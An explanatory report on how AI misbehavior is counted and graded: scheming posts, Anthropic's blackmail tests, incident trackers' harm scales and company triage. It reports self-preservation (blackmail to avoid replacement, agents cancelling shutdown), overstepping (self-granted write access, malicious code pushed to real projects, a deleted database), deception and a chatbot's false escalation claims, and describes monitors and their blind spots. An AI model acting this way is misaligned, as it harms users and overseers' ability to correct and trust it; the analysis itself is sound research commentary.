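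That doesn't show that the model judges these posts better than a person does. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's own, so it is easier to agree with. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also means that luck played some part in the result. The researchers had also deliberately included posts with clear examples of scheming and posts with none. Those are easier to tell apart than a post that deserves a 4 and one that deserves a 5, which is the distinction that decides whether a post becomes an incident.

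A bigger limit is that all the raters scored the same screenshots. High agreement means they read a screenshot in similar ways. If the screenshot was a good forgery, they could agree closely and all be wrong.

### Is the behavior becoming more common?

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that described a credible incident roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The increase is far too large to be due to chance, and people talking more about scheming can't explain all of it.

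More use of agents might explain the rise in incidents. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks people gave to agents in those months, so we can't calculate a rate per task from the incident counts. If people gave agents ten times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the rate fell by about half, even though incidents rose almost fivefold. If they gave agents only twice as many, the rate more than doubled. OpenClaw and several new coding agents came out during the study, so usage probably grew a good deal.

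The mix of posts could also have changed. A programmer whose agent deletes a file can often screenshot the evidence in a command window, while someone who distrusts a chatbot's tone has less to show. As more people used agents, the share of well-documented posts could have risen without any model getting worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and write that their method can't measure how prone models are to scheme. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, nevertheless reported that AI systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often" as in October.

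The Centre now runs the method continuously as its Loss of Control Observatory. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and had recorded 1,664 for the year by August 9.

"Nearly doubled" accurately describes July, but it depends on the comparison with June. The observatory counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7. That was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day, in March. June's figure works out at about 5.3 a day, half the March peak. Neither the drop by June nor the rebound in July is good evidence that AI models' behavior changed by a factor of two.

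The observatory believes its figures are too low. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognizes that it matters and posts about it on X, and that most of this year's posts came from software developers. The companies see far more incidents. In September, Parekh's *AI* (2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

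Eastern Eye also reported that the observatory was classifying a growing share of incidents as "higher severity". The label refers to the degree of deception or misalignment, and most of the cases caused no significant harm. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its owner the place. The agent apologized but couldn't put the stranger back in line. The deception is quite striking because the owner hadn't known about it, but the only harm was a missed gym class.

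The distinction can disappear quickly as people repeat a story. The July total was a count of posts, most of them about minor trouble. The OECD's monitor treated it as a single event, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, and labeled it an incident. The entry records direct and significant harm, and the software-written explanation under the label lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms.

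### The blackmail tests

Researchers know how many times they ran each laboratory test, while posts on X provide no comparable total. The weakness of laboratory tests is that somebody had to invent the situation.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in tests. The passage Willison quotes describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

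Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, which also explained that Anthropic had built this version so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the scenario allowed more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% therefore applies to a test that left Opus 4 few options, put blackmail material in its inbox, and used a prompt that pointed it towards its own goals. The rate should be far lower in an office that uses the model to answer email.

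Many headlines about Claude Opus 4's blackmail didn't mention that it happened in a fictional test. Fox Business ran *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* and described the affair as "fabricated" in the line below the headline. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, explained in a summary under the headline that the test was fictional. Ynetnews described the scenario in the text of *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, but the headline misidentified the target, who was an engineer at a fictional company and not one of the model's creators at Anthropic. Readers of the articles could learn that no real person had received a threat, but people who saw only the headlines would probably have thought that someone had.

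A second misunderstanding concerned Anthropic's risk scale. The company had rated Opus 4 at Level 3 of 4, the highest rating it had given any model until then, and articles reported this next to the blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the rating was largely about whether the model could help someone produce nuclear or biological weapons. That was a more important safety finding than the blackmail, though less entertaining to read about.

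In June, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several companies. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, noted that Anthropic emphasized the problem wasn't unique to Claude. In one scenario, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Because models from separate companies behaved so similarly, a peculiarity of Claude's training is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be a peculiarity of the scenario, which was the same for all the models.

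The models may have recognized the scenario as fiction and played along, since an office affair that comes to light just before a shutdown looks contrived. Anthropic checked this by asking Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed at least as often when it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, and it suggests that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The result isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its choice.

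### Chimpanzees and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, criticized the field of scheming research, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of the ape researchers believed their animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later studied videos of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Similarly, when a scenario supplies a motive, a secret and a prompt about long-term goals, the model's behavior may reflect the researchers' own suggestions.

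Summerfield and colleagues argue that the new work repeats three old mistakes: attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adds more specific complaints in its summary of the paper. Some studies had no clear hypothesis or control condition. Some didn't separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Other people often exaggerated the findings when they repeated them.

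The Center for AI Safety agreed that researchers should clearly mark anecdotes and humanlike descriptions as informal, and that careless work could make the field look alarmist. But it defended words like "thinking" as useful shorthand, because a purely mechanical description of a model's behavior can be long and hard to follow. It also argued that researchers have limited control over how the public interprets their work, and that the field has to move quickly as well as carefully.

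The reply is fair about the headlines, which Anthropic didn't write, but less convincing about the language, because some of the strongest wording was Anthropic's own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how humanlike wording affects readers, reprints parts of the June post, in which Anthropic wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and that the blackmail came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". The evidence for "deliberate" was largely the reasoning the models had written down. "The model wrote out a plan to blackmail the engineer and then sent the threat" would have been nearly as short and much harder to dispute.

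According to the same post, Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use, but few headlines repeated this.

Later work has weakened the claim that such behavior appears only in contrived tests. The Center for AI Safety describes a plainer scenario tested by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. Agents working on a mundane task learned that their computer was about to shut down, and their instructions told them to let it happen. Most of the agents still tried to cancel the shutdown in some trials. The scenario included no affair to exploit and no hint that the agents should protect themselves, so it is harder to argue that the researchers designed it to produce the behavior. However, an agent trying only to finish its task would do the same thing, so the result is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

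Shaffer Shane and colleagues presented their incidents partly to answer AISI's criticism. Their examples come from people who were trying to get work done. In one, Gemini changed its own access to a code repository from read to write. In another, Gemini had refused to transcribe a video, and Claude got it to comply by claiming that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. None of the paper's examples involves blackmail. The matplotlib agent came closest, but it published its attack without threatening to first.

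This evidence answers the objection about unrealistic settings but not the one about anecdotes. The 698 posts from X are still anecdotes, and people chose to share them because they were striking. The companies could provide better evidence, since their logs also contain the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

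## How do incident trackers score harm?

Incident trackers mostly grade the damage rather than the model's motives. Every grade depends on earlier decisions about which events to list and how much harm to count in one entry.

### What counts as one entry?

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). They treat a news article as a report and give the event it describes a numbered incident ID. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach later articles about the same event to the existing ID. Editors can also group variants, which Paeth and colleagues define as incidents that have the same causes and AI system as a known incident, and similar harms. Incident IDs had passed 1,600 by August 2026.

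The list's growth is a poor measure of how often AI does harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incident IDs from May through July. About 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched for older local cases.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software for the same work. According to the OECD, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. Another model compares each new case with the ten most similar ones on the list and decides whether to merge them. That model also fills in a severity field, using the top three articles. In early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

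That is roughly 12 times the AIID's total, but the two lists cover different things. The monitor's hazards for December 1 include Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put a data center in orbit. Another entry from that day combines real attacks on the Canadian government with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The Canadian attacks apparently also have their own entry. The software labeled the combined entry an incident and gave the simulated break-in as an example of "realized harm".

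A third list, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, draws on similar public reports but uses different methods, according to Paeth and colleagues. Including controversies makes it broader in principle, since people can argue about a system that hasn't hurt anyone.

Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests. The other three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and presumably account for nearly all of the cases. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is sixfold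 when counted in entries and at least 5,000-fold when counted in cases, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

### Georgetown's scale

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early severity scale for the AI Incident Database (AIID), and CSET annotators applied it to 100 incidents. The database's *CSETv0* page defines the levels roughly as follows.

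| Level | Harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | People injured but not killed, or a material effect on money, property, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of a region or country | 6 |
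| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | At most 1 |

The annotators marked another 16 as unclear. They recorded deaths in eight incidents, but at most seven incidents are graded severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower grade or no grade.

Every level above negligible also covers harm that almost happened. A car that just misses a pedestrian can get the same grade as one that kills her, and only a separate field shows whether the harm occurred. That field lists 41 incidents with harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases.

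CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm from intangible harm. Tangible harm is an observable injury, loss or damage, such as a broken arm or an empty bank account. Intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy, has no direct physical or material effect that an observer could confirm. CSET argues that data on tangible harm is more consistent and easier to analyze.

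Chatbot misbehavior is hard to grade because the first effect of a chatbot's words is usually intangible, such as Vidhay Reddy's fear after Gemini told him to die. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions reduced disagreements between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring their own experience and culture to the task.

### MIT's 13 categories

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, applies a newer scale to the whole AIID. It grades each incident in several categories instead of giving it one overall grade. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 categories, each with five levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Ten are based on CSET's work. Four of these cover physical damage to people, their property, infrastructure and the environment. A fifth covers lost money. The other five are malicious content, differential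 treatment (such as discrimination), privacy, civil and human rights, and democracy.

MIT later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

According to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the scale attaches measurable criteria to its levels. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a related scale with such criteria to collect experts' judgments about future risks. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. The tracker's own thresholds are probably much lower, since 10 incidents in its data are rated 5 for direct financial harm.

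That count comes from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which analyzed the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents. The paper also prints some of the ratings for the AIID's first three entries, which show how the scale is applied.

| Entry | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | YouTube's app for children showed them disturbing videos | 3 for malicious content |
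| Incident 2 | A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital | 2 for physical harm |
| Incident 3 | A Boeing 737 crashed after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 189 people died | 4 for physical harm |

The disturbing videos have a higher severity level than the 24 hospital visits. The scale allows this because Mylius doesn't claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a 3 is worse than a 2 only within the same category. But a chart that puts all the 3s in one bar can lead readers to compare them anyway.

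### How language models assign the grades

Reading every report by hand would take too long, so a language model does the scoring. In the pipeline Mylius described, the model first reads the reports, summarizes the incident and lists the harms. It then grades the severity of those harms from the list alone. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary from this second step because it had contributed to mistakes.

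This is a sensible way to limit how much a reporter's alarm affects the grade. It can't remove the effect completely, because the model's list of harms is still based on the alarming article. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so a person can trace a strange grade to its source.

In spot checks, Mylius found that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. For physical harm, two points is the difference between the bear repellent incident and the plane crash. Errors were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that involve counting.

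The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares harm ratings from eight language models with a consensus reached by two experts. The experts first graded 10 incidents separately in 10 harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings, and then discussed their disagreements to reach the consensus. Several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the experts had agreed with each other before the discussion.

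However, the experts had not agreed with each other very well. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31, which MIT calls "fair", compared with 0.70 for the two experts in the study of scheming posts. A model can match that 0.31 level of agreement and still disagree with a careful person quite often.

The low score may make the experts look worse than they were. Kappa discounts chance agreement, which is high when one grade is very common. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, or 78%, have a 1 for direct financial harm. Two people who assigned 1s at random at that rate would both choose 1 about 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78). Raters can therefore agree on most incidents and still have a low kappa, because the statistic depends heavily on the few serious incidents, which are also the ones readers care about.

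The test used ten incidents, which is too few to choose a model with much confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the human standard on harm severity, but it was also the least consistent of the eight. Across all the classification tasks, it gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out the three newest categories, including psychological harm, which is hard to score under any system.

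MIT also warns of score-range bias, in which a model puts most of its ratings in a narrow part of the scale. This is hard to detect from the ratings alone, because a model should give mostly 1s for financial loss if most incidents cost nobody any money. To find the bias, someone would have to collect incidents that people had graded from 1 to 5 and check whether the model's ratings were spread as widely.

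### Nineteen actions and little damage

A July 2026 hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is hard to score on any harm scale. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Many were allegedly deceptive attempts to get real developers to accept malicious code. According to the entry, AISI contained the activity and nobody identified any resulting harm.

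Even so, it lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as parties that the agents "harmed". This is probably because Atherton and McGregor use the same field for people who were harmed and people who were nearly harmed. A program that counted victims from this field would get the wrong total.

Here is how a person might grade the episode on MIT's scale. The grades are only an illustration and are not the tracker's own.

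| Category | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, infrastructure, property, environmental | No known damage | 1 in each |
| Financial | A little of the maintainers' time | 1 |
| Malicious content | An agent sent malicious code to a real project | 2 |
| Privacy | An agent researched the project's maintainers | 1 or 2 |
| Psychological | Invented people put pressure on a maintainer | 1 or 2 |
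| Epistemic | Developers received messages from people who did not exist | 1 or 2 |
| Differential treatment, rights, democracy, child exploitation | Nothing | 1 in each |

The highest grade is 2, regardless of how the doubtful grades are decided. That grade fairly describes the damage and correctly reflects that the agents bothered real people, which a grader who dismissed it all as a laboratory test would miss.

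If the maintainer had accepted the code, other programs might have installed it automatically, and the grade for infrastructure or property could have risen to 3 or 4. The agent's behavior would have been the same. The low grade depends partly on how careful the maintainer was, and another maintainer may be less careful.

The grade also leaves out how often the behavior occurred. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but the grade would still be 2 if it had done so in one run or in 40, as long as nobody got hurt.

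CSET's early scale would probably rate the episode higher because it includes near misses. The episode would be at least moderate if the malicious code came close to affecting people's property. The two scales treat near misses differently, so their grades would differ even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### How should a tracker add up the grades?

Thirteen grades are hard to fit in a headline, so people want a single score. One of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's preset charts uses the highest grade in any category. This keeps many 1s from obscuring a grave harm, but it gives an incident with one 3 the same score as an incident with five 3s.

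Adding the grades would reflect that breadth, but it can rank a minor incident above the plane crash. If the crash had a 4 for physical harm and a 1 in the other 12 categories, its sum would be 16. An incident that caused only minor trouble, with eight 2s and five 1s, would have a sum of 21. The sum treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although nothing in the scale justifies that.

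A third choice is to count incidents graded at least moderate in several categories. The number of such incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. This count could depend on how much reporters wrote, because a long investigation is likely to mention more kinds of harm than a short news item.

In the data that Giudici and colleagues analyzed, each incident had three grades in each of 10 categories, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, for instance, the lost records were direct harm, and the trouble for customers who arrived to collect cars was indirect harm. Inferred harm is what the grader concludes from the account of the incident. The 1,498 incidents had 44,940 grades in total.

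Giudici and colleagues computed an index that rises as more of a category's incidents receive high grades. Malicious content ranked first for direct harm, and financial loss ranked first for inferred harm. Physical harm ranked only seventh out of ten for direct harm. Most incidents in the database injure nobody, so this low rank doesn't mean that injuries matter less than malicious content.

Giudici and colleagues then combined the three kinds of harm, and the ranking nearly reversed, with environmental damage first and malicious content last. They suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities.

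The reason for the reversal is in the formula. This second index sorts a category's incidents into five piles, one for each level of severity, and measures how unequal the piles are. If all the incidents were in one pile, that pile would be five times the average size and the others would be empty. The distance between the full pile and an empty one would be 5√3, because there are three kinds of harm. The formula counts eight such pairs (four empty piles, each compared in both directions), so the index would be

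8 × 5√3 ÷ (2 × 3 × 5²) ≈ 0.462

The index for environmental damage is 0.461 because nearly all the incidents have the same grade, "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reported that only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. The index would be almost the same, 0.462, if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on which grade the incidents share.

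Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, and that caution should count for more than the ranking. Environmental damage may still deserve attention, but a lack of recorded damage is not a good reason to prioritize it.

### One death or many wasted afternoons?

Every total also depends on a judgment about how many small harms equal a large one. On CSET's early scale, an easily remedied inconvenience is negligible, and the definition doesn't include the number of people affected. A problem that wastes an afternoon for a million people could therefore stay at the lowest level, while one death counts as severe. MIT acknowledges that its scale grades single incidents and so misses harm that builds up across many, such as job losses.

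In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and driving software and gave each severity level a weight.

| Level | Weight | Incidents | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 75 incidents, 72 (96%) fall in the two lowest levels. Minor incidents account for 65% of the weighted total, and the three substantial ones for only 17%. Different weights could easily make the substantial incidents count for more than the minor ones.

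The grades came from a field for impact on national security, as Abraham and colleagues explain. The field didn't measure injuries, so the 96% isn't evidence that these incidents were mild. The set includes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Both are graded below "substantial", the level given to a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

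Grading the two deaths as severe would have changed only two of the 75 grades but raised the weighted total by about half, from 180 to about 275. The 96% is also weak evidence of score-range bias, because most car crashes should get low grades on a national-security scale.

### The case for grading damage

Harm scales still have an advantage over attempts to grade scheming, because a grader doesn't need to know whether a model was playing a role, made a mistake or had a plan. People may never agree on whether a coding agent meant to deceive its user, but they can check whether it deleted a database. The same rules also apply to boring and frightening failures, so a threat that hurt nobody shouldn't get a high grade just because its wording is frightening.

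This argument is strongest for tangible harm, because a hospital record or a company's accounts can settle a dispute about an injury or a loss. The argument is weaker for fear, humiliation or false beliefs, which are often the harms a chatbot causes. Even for tangible harm, the trackers usually work from news reports and don't see these records.

The experts' low agreement also suggests that grading harm is less objective in practice than it sounds, and shows that avoiding questions about motive isn't enough to make graders agree. Experts agreed much better in the scheming study, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that study's sample included some deliberately clear cases.

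A tracker can also record near misses without guessing at motives, using facts that are as easy to check as repair costs. For Incident 1633, it could state that the damage was slight, that the agent submitted malicious code to a real project, that the attempt failed because a maintainer refused the code, and how many of Mythos 5's runs included unsanctioned actions.

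## How do AI companies triage reports about their own models?

Incident trackers mostly work from news stories, but the company that runs a model has the logs. Staff can look up the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, and count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack this material because companies contribute voluntarily and an agent's reasoning may be sensitive.

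Companies use these records for triage, which means sorting reports by urgency before fully investigating them. They publish only part of their process, and much of the public detail concerns OpenAI.

### OpenAI's alerts about its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's actions and written reasoning, and grades suspicious behavior by severity. The more severe cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

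OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions in the first five months of monitoring, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed the conversations that triggered these alerts. The real misbehavior OpenAI found was mostly agents being too eager to get around a restriction to finish a user's task.

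A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one of every 20,000. If it had raised one in every 1,000, reviewers would have faced more than 130 a day. So where a company draws the line between "low" and "moderate" depends partly on how many alerts its staff can review.

The absence of any case at the highest level is good news if the monitor would have detected one. OpenAI compared the monitor's results with employee reports and found that it had flagged everything employees reported, along with incidents they might have missed. This check is useful but fairly easy to pass, because employees report what they notice and the highest level is meant for behavior that an agent may be hiding. OpenAI also uses one AI system to grade another, so the two could share a blind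 spot. It tries to reduce this risk by checking sessions several times with different models, including older ones.

The result also applies only to the sessions OpenAI monitored. These made up more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later were running in tests without that monitoring.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated script asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model eventually began answering with orders to delete login keys, apparently aimed at whatever was asking. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to hijack the user's system. Some readers disagreed because they thought the model was trying to stop the questions. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring replied that deleting the keys probably wouldn't have stopped the questions, and thought the model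 was more likely repeating examples from its security training.

The immediate risk was low either way, assuming the script could only ask the time and not follow orders. How much the incident warns of future harm depends on who is right. A model that attacks whoever gives it a tedious job could do real damage if it were talking to an agent with access to files.

### What a bug bounty pays for

Outsiders who find a security flaw can often report it through a bug bounty, a program that pays for such reports. Payment usually rises with severity, so the rules also serve as a public severity scale. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have run bounties that cover AI products. They revise the terms often, and the table describes rules they announced between 2023 and 2025.

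| Company | What earns a high grade or payment | What happens to a merely offensive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An attacker makes a product act against its user, such as unlocking the user's door: up to $20,000 before bonuses | Excluded as a content problem |
| Microsoft | An attacker can reach another person's data, above all if that person doesn't have to click on anything | Excluded if only the person who prompted it is affected |
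| OpenAI | An exceptional security flaw: up to $20,000 in 2023 and $100,000 from 2025 | Excluded unless it has a security effect that others can verify |
| Anthropic | A "universal jailbreak", one method that unlocks many forbidden answers about weapons of mass destruction: up to $25,000 | Doesn't qualify on its own |

Anthropic's entry describes a special program for testing its safeguards, so the payments aren't directly comparable. But none of the four would pay for a screenshot of a chatbot being vicious to the person who posted it.

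OpenAI explained in 2023 that safety problems in a model's answers are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that solving them often takes substantial research. Google gave a similar reason when it opened its AI program in October 2025. Its engineers may have to retrain a model to change what it writes, and to diagnose the problem they need details such as the model version and the context, which a report sent from inside the product can include. Microsoft's exclusion is based more on who is harmed, since people who trick a chatbot into insulting them have not gained access to anyone else's account.

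These are good reasons for keeping strange text out of a security team's queue. The rules also reward several properties that make an episode risky, including access, reach and a practical route to harm. Under rules like these, the open database at Moltbook would rightly have ranked above the manifesto calling for the end of humanity, earning a large payment while the manifesto earned nothing.

But a bug bounty assumes an attacker. Nobody attacked ChatGPT to make it flatter people in April 2025, and nobody has shown that anyone tricked Gemini into telling Vidhay Reddy to die. A rejection from a bounty program means only that the report isn't about a security flaw. The behavior may still be harmful, so someone else at the company has to grade it.

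### Who reads the troubling conversations?

Users can report a harmful reply as a content problem, but they may not hear back. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's reporting form for the European Union. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held one conversation with ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, and reported harmful content. OpenAI answered one of the 20 reports within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test from one account, and OpenAI may have acted on other reports without replying. Without a reply, though, a parent who filed such a report wouldn't know whether anyone had read it.

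ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realized what had happened and wanted to tell OpenAI, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally" and said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) explains that both statements were false. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, went through more than a million words of the conversation and found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI therefore had a way to find this case without waiting for Brooks to report it.

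The cases a company's staff can triage depend on what the company searches for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud and influence operations, not for users in distress. A user like Brooks could have spent weeks in a worsening delusion without matching anything they were looking for.

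OpenAI now searches more widely. *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools that look for signs of harmful activity in what users write and do, and trained staff who review flagged conversations and accounts in context. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes AI judges that search millions of conversations for misbehavior by the model, quote the evidence and estimate the effect on the user. Some of the problems they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. Sorting problems by effect should help with failures that are hard to notice, like flattery, though what the user did afterward can only be estimated from the chat.

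In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it sends conversations in which someone is planning to hurt other people to a small team that can ban the account. If the reviewers decide there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, they may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

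"Imminent" is a hard standard to apply to a chat log because people who are angry or writing fiction may describe violence in detail. With a low threshold, police would visit people who were never going to hurt anyone. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting claim that OpenAI's threshold was too high, since the company had flagged the shooter's account and never told the authorities.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. If the next figure is 400, readers won't know whether users became more dangerous, the software improved or reviewers lowered their threshold. The regular reports due to begin in early 2027 would be more useful if they gave the number of conversations flagged and reviewed as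 well as the number referred.

OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT so that it withholds practical details about weapons from teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent, and can end chats with them that are fixated on violence. When the subject alone triggers a restriction, reviewers don't have to judge intent, but some teenagers with an innocent reason to ask will also be affected.

A tiny team at OpenAI has to deal with millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. OpenAI hasn't published how many conversations are waiting for review or the order in which reviewers read them.

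A backlog is hard to avoid at this scale, and a correct grade that arrives after three days is of little use to someone in immediate danger. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. A much smaller team would have to leave most of these conversations unread, so the software that ranks them largely determines which ones get reviewed.

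### When a company grades its own failures

A company has reasons to grade its own failures too low. A high grade can delay a product, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later cite the grade in court.

OpenAI's handling of security warnings before the Hugging Face attack is a possible example. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough to secure its models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. The warnings may have seemed less convincing before the attack, since a large company also receives warnings that come to nothing. The executives'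 reason is more troubling than their disagreement, because a release date has no bearing on how likely a model is to escape.

OpenAI handled the flattering GPT-4o update in a similar way. Khaleej Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Several employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI overrode the team's doubts because it had measured how much people liked the update but had only an impression of how it might harm them.

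However, embarrassment gives a company a reason to act once a screenshot has spread, even if the risk is small. Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations within days of Sydney making threats it couldn't carry out. But OpenAI staff saw an agent using a forbidden message board and the internet in late May 2026, and agents were still able to attack another company in July. The public didn't know about the message board, so OpenAI faced no outside pressure to fix it.

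xAI's record is less tidy. It stopped Grok's text replies soon after the chatbot praised Hitler, while X took more than two weeks to stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures. The images hurt far more people, but they also caused an international row, so a lack of embarrassment can't explain the delay. Another possible explanation is that many users wanted the image feature, while hardly anyone had a commercial reason to defend the Hitler posts. It is also easier to remove a bad instruction than to redesign a product.

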